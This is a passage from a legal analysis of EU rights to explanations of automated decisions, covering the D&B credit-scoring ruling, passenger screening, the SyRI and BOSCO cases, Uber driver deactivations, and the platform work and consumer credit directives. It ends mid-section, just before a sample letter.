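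A counterfactual alone would not tell the applicant that the bank had also looked at her record of past defaults, which earned her 20 of her 40 points. A bank that wants to be safe would list all the data it used and add the counterfactual.

### Whether the explanation is true

CK's main difficulty was that D&B's information contradicted its own assessment. An invented example shows how the same data could produce two such results. A company rates a customer out of 100 on her age, address and occupation, and gives her 80, 20 and 95. With equal weights, her average is 65. If address counts for 80 per cent and the other two for 10 per cent each, she gets 33.5. A phone operator that requires 50 would accept her on the first calculation and refuse her on the second. If she received only the first, she would not know that she was refused because of her address.

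The CJEU held that if D&B had withheld the profile it prepared for the phone operator, CK could demand it under her ordinary right of access. Separately, D&B had to explain the procedure and principles behind the actual profile, including why its result differed from the one she had received. This duty to explain concerns the procedure "actually applied", so a company cannot meet it with a plausible account of some other calculation.

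Advocate General Richard de la Tour would have given the person more scope to check the explanation than the judges did. Like the judges, who adopted his wording, he found a genuine right to an explanation, and he rejected any duty to hand over algorithms. But he wanted the explanation to describe the method, the criteria and their weighting, and to be complete enough for the person to verify "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He thought anonymised examples of similar cases could help the person understand the decision.

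The Vienna court had asked directly whether the information must allow this kind of check, but the CJEU's answer does not require it. The judges discussed checks only on the personal data used in a decision, which people can verify under another part of Article 15.

This omission matters for people in CK's position. D&B's explanation was short and easy to understand, but the Vienna court saw clear indications that it was untrue. Under the Advocate General's test, a customer could object merely because she could not check the company's explanation, whereas under the judgment she needs some reason to think that the company applied a different procedure. CK had such a reason, because her good score did not fit the refusal. If D&B had sent her a poor score with false reasons, she would probably have believed it. However, the Advocate General's test is also incomplete, because he did not say how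 someone could verify a score without the formula, which he thought she had no right to see.

### Trade secrets

D&B argued that its algorithm was a trade secret, and Austria's data protection act generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. Under Recital 63, access should not harm trade secrets, but the person should not be refused all information on that ground. The interests must be weighed in each case, and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

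A controller that considers part of the information secret, or considers that it contains other people's data, must now give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. A judge could therefore compare CK's score with the expert's 25 cases without telling CK whose cases they were.

This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company, which is a considerable gain for applicants. But the Vienna court foresaw that the customer cannot challenge the model if only the judge sees it. She could not object, for instance, if it treated a move to a cheaper flat as a warning sign. The authority or court also needs someone who can understand the model, and few people will pursue a case that far over €10 a month.

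Richard de la Tour expected conflicts over secrecy to be uncommon because he thought people have no right to the algorithm. Langenbucher and Bauer add that an explanation of a single score does not usually let anyone reconstruct the whole model. If they are right, D&B could have told CK which data had counted against her without revealing much about its model.

### Who chooses the explanation

Langenbucher and Bauer, professors at Goethe University in Frankfurt, are nevertheless unsure that the judgment helps consumers. Most consumers cannot understand a complex formula, but experts can, and mathematical methods exist for making a complicated model intelligible. They argue that by denying access to the formula, the CJEU shuts out the professionals who could audit the model and help people sue. They also worry about the company writing the explanation itself. Only the company has the model,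 so only it can generate counterfactuals, and it has an interest in choosing those that make its decisions look best. Outsiders would find such a selection hard to detect.

The judgment does not go as far as the objection about expert access suggests. The CJEU held that a bare formula is not enough, which leaves open whether a person might get the formula as well as an explanation. Advocate General Richard de la Tour wrote that controllers need not disclose their algorithms, though he would let them do so voluntarily if they added an explanation people could follow. The judges cited official guidelines under which a controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, but their formal answer does not repeat the Advocate General's exclusion. A customer advised by an expert could therefore ask a national court for parts of the formula, though it is uncertain whether the court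 would agree. The objection still has force in practice because few companies are likely to volunteer the formula.

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant but would have approved her if she had earned €300 more a month, or if she had lived in a different district. If it tells her only about the income, the explanation is true but flatters the lender, and she has no reason to suspect that her district played a part. This explanation would fall short under the judgment, because she must be able to understand which of her data the lender used, including her address. But the lender might fix it by adding "we also considered your address", without telling her how much the address mattered. The judgment makes it harder for a company to hide a factor, but leaves it a good deal of freedom to play one down. The Advocate General's proposed duty to state the weighting would have reduced that freedom.

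Langenbucher and Bauer want a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, that would examine the model, produce standardised explanations and give them to people on request. Data protection authorities can already examine a model when they investigate a complaint, because Article 58 of the GDPR entitles them to obtain all the information they need from a controller. The trade secret procedure also puts disputed material before an authority or a court, but only if the company claims a trade secret. If a lender makes no such claim and sends a flattering counterfactual that the customer believes, nobody will check it. An intermediary that wrote the explanations itself would close this gap, but it would need enough staff to understand every scoring model in use.

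### The proposal to change Article 22

The CJEU does not decide the dispute itself, so CK's case went back to Vienna. The CJEU's interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, but it depends on the text of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending that text as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data and privacy law. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (draft of 22 June 2026) combines the Commission's wording with changes by the member states, which the Council represents.

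The Commission's version of Article 22 would allow automated decisions only in the situations that are now exceptions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. This rewording matters less than an addition to the contract exception, because the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Under the addition, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, so a phone operator would not have to show why a clerk could not have assessed CK. The right to an explanation in Article 15 would remain, and if companies automated more decisions, more people would be entitled to an explanation.

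Another amendment could make that right harder to use. The Commission proposes to let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. Under this rule, D&B might have argued that CK really wanted a phone contract. That argument should fail, because contesting an automated decision is itself a right under the GDPR, but it could have delayed her further. The Council of the EU's June draft appears to require evidence of abusive intent instead.

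Member states have been reluctant to restructure Article 22. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise text that seemed to have dropped the Commission's change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The June draft amends the article, but the amendment appears to restore the right not to be subject to automated decisions. Member states kept revising the package until 21 October, when they agreed their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

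The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June, MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) noted that a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Rijo (2026) writes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the package has since drawn more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Negotiations on a final text can begin only after that, and Article 22 applies unchanged in the meantime.

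## Passenger screening and welfare-fraud detection: when the state cannot explain its system

Courts have gone further with public authorities than with D&B, which had to explain its score but was not told to stop scoring people. In June 2022, before it ruled on CK's case, the CJEU held that police units may not screen air passengers with self-learning systems that change their own criteria, partly because it might be impossible to tell why such a system had flagged someone. A Dutch court had already disapplied the rules behind a welfare-fraud system in 2020 because the state would not show how the system worked.

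### How passenger screening works

The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016 makes airlines send booking data for flights into and out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. The data include names, itineraries, means of payment and baggage. Member states may extend the scheme to flights within the EU.

The unit screens passengers by comparing them with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and by checking them against "pre-determined criteria". The Commission, quoted on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023), describes these criteria as drawing on past and current investigations to pick out passengers who fit an abstract profile. The aim is to find suspects the police do not yet know. A hypothetical rule might flag anyone who pays cash for a one-way ticket the day before departure and checks in no luggage.

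An official must review every match individually before the unit passes it on to the police. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening had been matched in error.

The Belgian human rights organisation Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive. The CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly (*Ligue des droits humains*, C-817/19).

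### Why the CJEU excluded self-learning systems

The CJEU relied first on the word "pre-determined". Criteria are not pre-determined if a system can change them, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. Suppose the program in the example found a pattern and began flagging passengers who had ordered a particular meal, without anyone having decided that meals should count. The new criterion might also single out members of one religion, and the CJEU held that the directive forbids such indirect discrimination as well as direct discrimination.

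The CJEU also thought that if a program gives no reason for a match, reviewing the match individually could become pointless, as could monitoring whether the screening is lawful. With the cash-ticket rule, the reviewing official can check each element and may learn that the passenger had lost her bank card. If the program gives no reason, he can see her booking but not what in it triggered the match.

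The passenger faces a similar problem in court. Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. To argue that the system flagged her because of her ethnic origin, she needs some way to establish why it did so. If neither she nor the judge can establish this, her right to go to court is of little use. The CJEU therefore treated opacity as a threat to the remedy, whereas in the D&B case it treated a poor explanation as something the company could correct.

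The CJEU also held that, before a passenger sues, the authorities need not reveal the criteria to her, but she must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that she can decide whether to go to court. Once she sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

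The scope of the exclusion is less clear. The CJEU's wording covers a short list of points that adjusts its own weights every night, because the list is self-learning, even though anyone could read it. The court's concern about opacity applies better to a neural network that its developers trained once and then froze, which perhaps nobody can follow. An authority might argue that it may use a frozen network after reviewing it, but it would still have to show a judge the grounds for each match. It could offer a SHAP chart, although Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes afterwards would apply. The CJEU did not examine any particular system or explanation method, and wrote only that understanding a match "might" be impossible.

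The ruling interprets one directive, but Article 47 applies wherever EU law does. A second article on Verfassungsblog (2023) applies the same reasoning to risk models in border control and notes that the Dutch data protection authority had questioned the use of profiling in decisions on short-stay visas.

### SyRI and the secret risk model

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "risk indication system") linked the files of Dutch public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Legislation gave it a legal basis in 2014, without any meaningful debate in parliament, according to OpenGlobalRights. Municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and others could ask the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project. The rules allowed projects to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and benefits.

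The system gave people points for each "risk indicator" they met, with more points for rarer indicators. A total above a set threshold produced a potential match. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then checked for errors and decided whether to issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating.

In a hypothetical case, a woman receives benefits as a single person. She gets 35 points for using a lot of water for someone living alone and 20 for a mismatch in her housing records. The threshold is 50, so she becomes a potential match. A leaking pipe may have caused the high water use, which she could easily explain if asked. But nobody had to tell her about the risk report, which could stay on a register for two years. An earlier Dutch project did compare benefit recipients' living arrangements with their water consumption, in 65 municipalities.

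The Hague District Court ruled for civil society organisations that had sued the state (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The state had not disclosed the risk model, its indicators or the data used in particular projects, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. It also assured the judges that SyRI was a "simple decision tree" and did not use deep learning, but the judges could not check this. They accepted that no deep learning was in use at the time, but found that the legislation left room for it.

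If the state's account was accurate, SyRI may have been easy to explain. Officials could not give reasons because the state had chosen secrecy, whereas the CJEU was worried about systems that their operators cannot understand. The woman with the leaking pipe is equally badly off in both situations, because an interpretable model helps her only if somebody explains it to her or to a judge.

The Hague District Court assessed SyRI under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right if the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate aim, such as the country's economic well-being. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need, and nobody had contested the state's figures, which included €153 million in social security fraud. The legislation failed because it did not strike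 a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on private life.

The judges gave two main reasons. The first was that outsiders could not verify the model, so it was hard to see how a person could defend herself against a risk report. It was also impossible to assess whether the state had done enough to prevent discrimination, which was a serious concern because it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The inspectorate's human check did not solve this, because how its analysts made the final selection was also secret. The second reason was the amount of data. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not process, and no independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began.

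The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of further legal safeguards to compensate for it. The ruling is therefore narrower than the usual summary, that a court banned a secret algorithm. A state could still keep a model secret if, for instance, an independent body examined it first, though the judges did not say which safeguards would be enough.

The court found that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life, but did not decide whether it was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It also left open whether the legislation was clear enough to serve as a legal basis, whether it violated the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, and whether SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The claimants won without seeing the risk models, which the court refused to order the state to disclose because the claimants could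 seek them in the administrative courts.

### The childcare benefits affair and the duty to give reasons

In a separate Dutch scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over more than a decade and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Amnesty International reported later that year that the authority had used a self-learning model to select claims for checks, with nationality as one of its risk factors. An official had to review high-scoring claims but received no information about why they had scored highly. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

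The strict interpretation of the law at the time was also a cause. A family could lose its entire allowance over a small error, and a good explanation of the model's score would not have changed that. But if the authority had been required to tell families what they had done wrong, it would have found out much sooner that in many cases it could not do so.

Public bodies in the EU had to give reasons for their decisions long before algorithms became a concern. The founding treaty of 1957 required the European institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, as Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU does now. Article 41 of the Charter obliges the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. The CJEU treats this duty as a general principle that also binds national authorities when they apply EU law, and national administrative law usually imposes a similar duty.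 *Evolving AI-based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) argues that these requirements still apply when authorities automate their decisions, and that automated systems can be made to meet them.

Explaining the model is not enough to meet this duty. Suppose an office stops the benefit of the woman with the leaking pipe and writes to her that she scored 55 points, 35 of them for water consumption. That may be a faithful explanation, but high water consumption is not a legal ground for stopping a benefit. In a proper statement of reasons, the office would say that the benefit is for people who live alone, that an inspector found on 4 March that she lived with a partner, and which provision applies. She could then dispute the inspector's finding.

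However, the second letter gives no reason for the inspector's visit. If the office sent inspectors only to households with foreign surnames, every letter could be correct even though the selection was discriminatory. The justification Górski calls for may be enough for a refused loan, where the applicant mainly wants to know whether the refusal was right. In fraud detection, the selection itself can be unjust, so people also need an explanation of how the system chose them. The duty to give reasons usually applies to the final decision, so the claimants in the SyRI case needed Article 8.

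The Dutch Council of State's advisory division took a stricter view in an opinion quoted in the SyRI judgment. It wrote that an authority cannot properly justify its actions if it bases them even partly on a self-learning system whose conclusions its staff do not understand. This seems too strict where an inspector later finds independent evidence, but it is right where the decision rests mainly on the score, as it did for parents who had to prove their innocence.

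### The Spanish ruling on BOSCO

The most important recent ruling concerns BOSCO, a much simpler program that checks whether people in Spain qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The electricity company enters the applicant's data, and the program returns yes, no or "unable to check", but does not show the reasons for a "no".

*The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article by the free-software campaign group FSFE, describes a retired widow whom BOSCO rejected because of her income, although her status entitled her to the discount whatever her income. It also reports that after everyone had to reapply, about 1.5 million of an estimated 4.5 million eligible people got the discount. Those figures are weak evidence of faults in BOSCO, because many eligible people may never have applied.

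The transparency foundation Civio (2025) first asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council gave it the technical specification and test results but withheld the code as intellectual property, and two courts upheld that decision. On 11 September 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. It held that only the code allows someone to check whether the program follows the law, so a description of what the program is meant to do was not enough. Unlike an official's mistake, which may affect one applicant, a mistake in the code affects everyone in the same position.

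The Supreme Court gave little weight to intellectual property in a program that the state had written to carry out its own public duties. It also rejected the argument that disclosure would help hackers, because that argument applies to all software and would rule out any access. Civio could be required to sign a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

The CJEU, by contrast, held in the D&B case that a bare formula is not an adequate explanation. The two rulings are compatible because CK needed an explanation she could understand, whereas Civio needed something it could test. A watchdog with programmers can now do such testing in Spain, at least on public systems, although Langenbucher and Bauer feared that the CJEU had denied it to experts.

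*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) goes further and argues that public algorithms should meet the same transparency standards as regulations, because they too determine decisions in advance. The argument is convincing for BOSCO, which translates published rules into code. It is harder to apply to a system trained on data, whose source code may show only how the training worked, while the criteria lie in millions of numerical weights that a lawyer cannot compare with a statute. The ruling also does not bind courts outside Spain. FSFE mentions a Dutch case in which a volunteer failed to obtain the code of a parliamentary video app.

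### Secrecy against fraud, and the opacity of officials

The Dutch state's argument for secrecy has some merit. One indicator the government made public was a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year. Anyone hiding income could then spread the money over several accounts. Publishing the exact threshold as well would make evasion even easier.

But people may also adjust to a system by complying with the rules. If they learn that the state compares addresses and start registering where they really live, the system has achieved its purpose. With BOSCO there is even less to hide, because the conditions for the discount are already in the law. If the program applies them correctly, applicants can pass only by qualifying or by lying about the facts. Secrecy is easier to defend for thresholds and combinations of indicators than for the types of data a system uses.

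Even then, a model can be kept secret from the public and still be shown to a judge. Under *Ligue des droits humains*, a judge must be able to examine the criteria, much as companies that claim trade secrets must now show the disputed material to an authority or court. The AI Act's right to an explanation also does not apply where other laws provide for exceptions. The Dutch state went much further and did not give even the judges information they could verify.

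Another objection is that human decisions are opaque too. An inspector who picks files on a hunch may not know what prompted it, and the reasons he later writes down may not be the real ones. It would be odd to forbid a model that makes fewer mistakes merely because nobody can explain its decisions.

One reply is that a superior or a judge can question an inspector, and that his prejudices affect only the files he handles, while a model can apply the same prejudice to a whole country. This shows that inspectors' errors are easier to contain, but not that inspectors are fairer. A better reply is that auditors can test a model in ways they cannot test a person. They could run it on 10,000 invented households, change only the nationality and count how many scores rise. An inspector would not agree to review that many files, and if he did, he would soon guess the purpose of the test. If officials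 are as opaque as the objection assumes, this kind of testing is the main advantage of replacing them with software, and the state loses it by letting nobody examine the model.

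## Uber and Ola drivers and the Platform Work Directive

Ride-hailing companies use software throughout the day to decide which driver gets each ride, what it pays and whose account to block. Drivers for Uber and its Indian competitor Ola used the GDPR's right of access to ask how these decisions worked. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British trade union, supported them. Most of the drivers worked in the United Kingdom, but they sued in Amsterdam because both companies had Dutch subsidiaries.

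A driver who had lost his account wanted to contest the decision. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that the drivers had another motive, as they said the degree of algorithmic control matters for proving that they are employees.

The Amsterdam District Court gave them little of what they wanted in 2021. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled mostly in their favour, in three judgments:

| Automated process | What the company had disclosed | Human involvement | What it had to explain |
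|---|---|---|---|
| Uber: closing accounts for suspected fraud | An accusation of fraud, with details for only one of four drivers | Symbolic for three drivers, real for the fourth | To the three drivers, the factors behind the decision and their weights |
| Uber: matching, pricing and ratings | A general description of the data | Not the main dispute, which was about the effect on drivers | How it uses drivers' data and profiles |
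| Ola: fraud scores, earnings profiles and ride allocation | Digital files and copies of documents | None that took the decisions outside Article 22 | How scores and profiles affect drivers' work and fares |

### Real and symbolic human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so Uber argued that people had decided to close the accounts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then examined other facts before deciding. The district court had accepted this explanation.

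WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the Court of Appeal saw no examples or figures showing that Uber's risk team in Kraków had spoken to blocked drivers before deciding whether to close their accounts. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown its review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". They decided differently for the fourth driver because Uber had interviewed him first.

An interview is a reasonable sign of human involvement, but the interviewer may still have to follow the software. It would be more useful to know how often the team overruled the software. If the team cleared 300 of 1,000 flagged drivers, its review probably mattered. If it cleared two, either the software was very accurate or the team was accepting its flags without real review. Uber could test this by secretly adding accounts the software had not flagged and checking whether the team ruled against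 those too.

The dispute over ride matching was about whether the decisions significantly affected drivers, which Article 22 also requires. The district court thought they did not, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists matching, pricing, ratings and fraud scores among the processes that met the test. The appeal ruling makes sense because small losses add up. A driver who gets two fewer €9 rides a day loses €4,500 over 250 working days.

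### Factors, weights and Uber's response

The Court of Appeal required the companies to provide information on the factors behind a decision and "their respective 'weighting' at an aggregate level", which means, roughly, how much each factor counts in general. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) describes this as an explanation that lets drivers understand the reasons for a decision. The court required more than the CJEU did two years later in the D&B case, when the CJEU did not make the company state weights. The Court of Appeal also rejected the companies' trade secret defence. They could have disclosed part of the information, so withholding all of it was neither necessary nor proportionate.

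On 5 October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied fully because it had failed to explain its decisions to two of the drivers, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. Uber had told them more about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part of the decisions. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

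The district court did accept, for the time being, the explanation Uber had given a third driver. An automated rule had looked at how many cancelled rides had earned him a cancellation fee, how many rides he had completed, and the ratio between cancelled and completed rides. It signalled possible fraud because he had collected a disproportionate number of fees in a short period. A driver can respond to that explanation, for example by showing that a street festival had blocked the pick-up point and passengers kept giving up. The explanation is also simple enough that technical difficulty hardly justifies withholding it, at least for this rule.

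The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated suspensions and deactivations. *Automated decisions*, a statement by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the investigation, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes. The fine goes to the Dutch state, unlike the daily penalties, which were owed to the drivers.

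### What platforms must disclose under the directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, in October 2024. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. By the first working day at the latest, a platform must tell them in writing:

- which data and behaviour its automated systems monitor, including customer ratings, and for what purpose
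- which kinds of decisions the systems take or support
- the main parameters of those decisions, their relative importance, and how a worker's data or behaviour influences the result
- the grounds on which it may restrict, suspend or close an account, or refuse payment

Workers also have a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. The platform must give them access to a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss and explain the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, it must also provide written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. This rule would have required Uber to give written reasons by that deadline to the three drivers it accused of fraud without providing details.

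A worker or her representative can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise written reply. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The people who oversee the systems must have the authority to overrule automated decisions, and the platform may not punish these overseers for doing so. Experiments on human overseers give some reason to doubt that they will use this authority often.

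### How these rights differ from those in the GDPR

The clearest difference concerns partly automated decisions. The Court of Appeal held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to information about the logic only if the decision was solely automated. The fourth Uber driver lost this claim because someone had interviewed him. Metikoš criticises this reading and prefers that of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request even though the decision was not fully automated. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling later helped people whose scores a decision-maker relies on heavily, but a company can still avoid the duty to explain by adding a thorough human review. This is not possible under the directive, which also covers decisions that a system merely supports. Without this wider coverage, the directive's requirement that a human decide on closing accounts would have deprived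 many drivers of an explanation.

The directive also gives rights to workers' representatives. Under the GDPR, drivers can authorise an organisation to act for them, but access remains an individual right to one's own data. The directive entitles representatives to comprehensive and detailed information about the systems. At least every two years, the platform must involve them in evaluating how individual decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, and must share the results with them. Only employees' representatives have the right to an expert's help, which the platform must pay for if it has more than 250 platform workers in the country. The old dispute over whether drivers are employees therefore still affects how well they can examine an algorithm.

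The GDPR places the duty to explain on the controller, which can meet it with a letter alone. A contact person can answer follow-up questions, such as whether the fraud rule makes any allowance for road closures. This works well when the rule is simple. If the warning came from a model with hundreds of inputs, the contact person might have only a SHAP chart to go by and be unable to tell the driver anything beyond what it shows.

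### Which countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) identifies the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), written on the eve of the deadline, reports that about half of the remaining countries were debating legislation. Eurofound (2026), the EU agency for living and working conditions, recorded that Germany had not published a draft by late September. The Czech government hopes to apply the main provisions from January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová,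 2026).

A worker generally cannot rely on an untransposed directive against a private company, so drivers in the other 23 countries must use the GDPR and existing national law. In Spain, for example, works councils have been entitled since 2021 to information about the algorithms that affect working conditions. Most of the drivers who won in Amsterdam worked in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU, so the directive would not help them even if every member state applied it.

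### Gaming the system and finding collective patterns

Uber argued in Amsterdam that explaining its fraud checks would let people get around them. As with SyRI, this is a better reason for hiding exact limits than for hiding which behaviour looks suspicious. The district court accepted an explanation that named the behaviour, and the driver could answer the accusation without knowing the limit.

The gaming argument is weaker for pay and ride allocation, where "gaming" may just mean that drivers respond to incentives. A driver who learns that short rides at lunchtime pay badly may stop accepting them. Uber might dislike this, but it is not fraud. Drivers who go offline together to create a shortage and push up fares are a harder case.

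The workers object that an explanation given to one person can be true and still hide what happens to the group. Uber might tell a driver, for example, that a ride paid €11 because of distance, duration and local demand. If a colleague got €12 for the same ride at the same time, neither of them would know. They would have to compare many rides to find out whether, for instance, drivers who had accepted low fares in the past were getting lower offers.

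Drivers have already used individual access requests for this purpose. In 2021, Uber and Ola argued that drivers were abusing their access rights to strengthen their bargaining position, but the district court rejected this argument, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. The Commission's proposed rule against abusive access requests could let companies make the argument again. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* (2023) supports this collective use, but points out that legislators did not design the rights for it and that workers face barriers to using them.

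A pending Dutch class action against Uber draws on pooled trip data obtained through access requests. The summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that automated pay and ride allocation reduced drivers' earnings. The foundation bringing the case commissioned the economic consultancy Oxera to analyse the data. Oxera's preliminary estimate is that 48 per cent of the drivers in the Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British dataset, the share was 66.7 per cent and the average loss £5,337.

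These figures come from a claimant, and no court has tested them yet. Drivers who requested their data may have had the most reason to complain, and hourly earnings can also fall because more drivers join the platform. Even so, an explanation of a single fare could not have raised the question. The Dutch figure also means that about half the drivers in the dataset did not lose income, so asking one or two would have proved little.

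Uber's worry becomes more serious, however, when drivers pool their explanations. If fifty drivers compare theirs and find that everyone blocked had a cancellation ratio above 31 per cent, while nobody below 29 per cent was blocked, they know the limit lies between 29 and 31 per cent. The same comparison that reveals an unfair pay pattern can help fraudsters. Giving the details to representatives and their expert is better than withholding them from everyone, since EU rules on consulting employees already allow companies to share sensitive information in confidence. The representatives would still need data on what different drivers were offered for similar rides. A list of parameters and their relative importance cannot show them that, and the two-yearly evaluation might not either, because the platform does the evaluation itself.

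## The Consumer Credit Directive: explaining a loan refusal

Under the EU's new consumer credit rules, borrowers can ask for an explanation even if a human made the final decision, as platform workers can under their own rules. The borrowers' right is in Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026.

Before lending, a creditor must assess whether the consumer can repay. It may not use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, take information from social networks, or rely on credit history alone. It may lend only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to meet her obligations. The aim is to protect her from taking on too much debt, so a refusal can be in her interest.

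### What a refused applicant can demand

If the assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", the consumer has a right to human intervention by the creditor. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, divides this into three safeguards:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision
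- the chance to express her own point of view
- a review of the assessment and the decision

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive makes the explanation part of the human intervention, which suggests that a letter no employee has read would not be enough.

A creditor that rejects an application must inform the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her so, and tell her that she has a right to human assessment and how she can contest the decision. She gets an explanation only if she asks. Article 18 sets no deadline for the explanation or the review, whereas a platform has two weeks to answer a worker's request for review. The article also does not require the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the software.

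### Why "involves" reaches further than "solely"

The GDPR's right to an explanation is limited to solely automated decisions, so even after the SCHUFA ruling it may not cover a bank whose clerks often depart from the score. Under the directive, an applicant can demand an explanation if even one step was automated, including when a clerk read her bank statements, phoned her and treated the score as one of five considerations. Górski considers the directive much clearer than the GDPR on this point.

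The right to an explanation also does not depend on AI, so a bank that uses a short formula owes an explanation just as much as one that uses a neural network. A borrower who asked for €9,000 and was offered €3,000 could also use the right, because it does not require a refusal.

The creditor owes the explanation even if an outside agency calculated the score. This spares the consumer a separate dispute with the agency, like CK's with D&B, but the creditor may not know how the agency calculated the score. Górski notes that companies that share responsibility for a model may not know how the others' parts work, sometimes because of trade secrets. A bank that buys scores will need a contract that requires the agency to provide this information.

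Górski regards the directive as the main source of a right to an explanation in consumer lending, because the AI Act's right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. But he finds its content "anything but clear". The "logic" to be explained could mean anything from the mere fact that the bank used software to the complete formula. He uses the GDPR to interpret the directive because their wording is similar. On that approach, the D&B judgment would require the creditor to explain intelligibly the procedure it actually applied.

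### Which countries have transposed it

Member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025, a year before they were due to apply them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* says the Commission sent formal notices to 23 member states, all except Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia, for not reporting full transposition. In January 2026 the Commission gave more than 20 countries two months to report their measures on this directive and on rules for distance selling of financial services, according to MLex's *EU tells more than 20 countries to apply consumer finance laws* (2026).

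Some countries have since caught up. Austria is transposing the directive through a Consumer Credit Act of 2026, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement by the Austrian retail association Handelsverband. New rules have applied in Germany since 20 November, the news site inFranken reports in *Ab November 2026*. Two days later, Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) found that implementation still varied between countries. Where national rules are missing, borrowers have to fall back on the GDPR, as platform workers do.

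The new rules also cover "buy now, pay later" offers, where shoppers expect an answer at the checkout. A lender may therefore have to explain why it refused credit for a €60 purchase. Handelsverband welcomes the protection against debt but warns of high administrative costs. For such small sums, lenders will probably send a standard letter.

### Two letters to the same applicant

The refused applicant in the worked example scored 40 points and needed 60. Suppose she asked for €9,000 over three years, with repayments of €290 a month. After rent, living costs and a car loan, she has €170 a month left, and the bank treats income as sufficient if this remainder covers the repayments. It treats an address as long-held after three years, and she moved 14 months ago.

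A letter of attributions might read:

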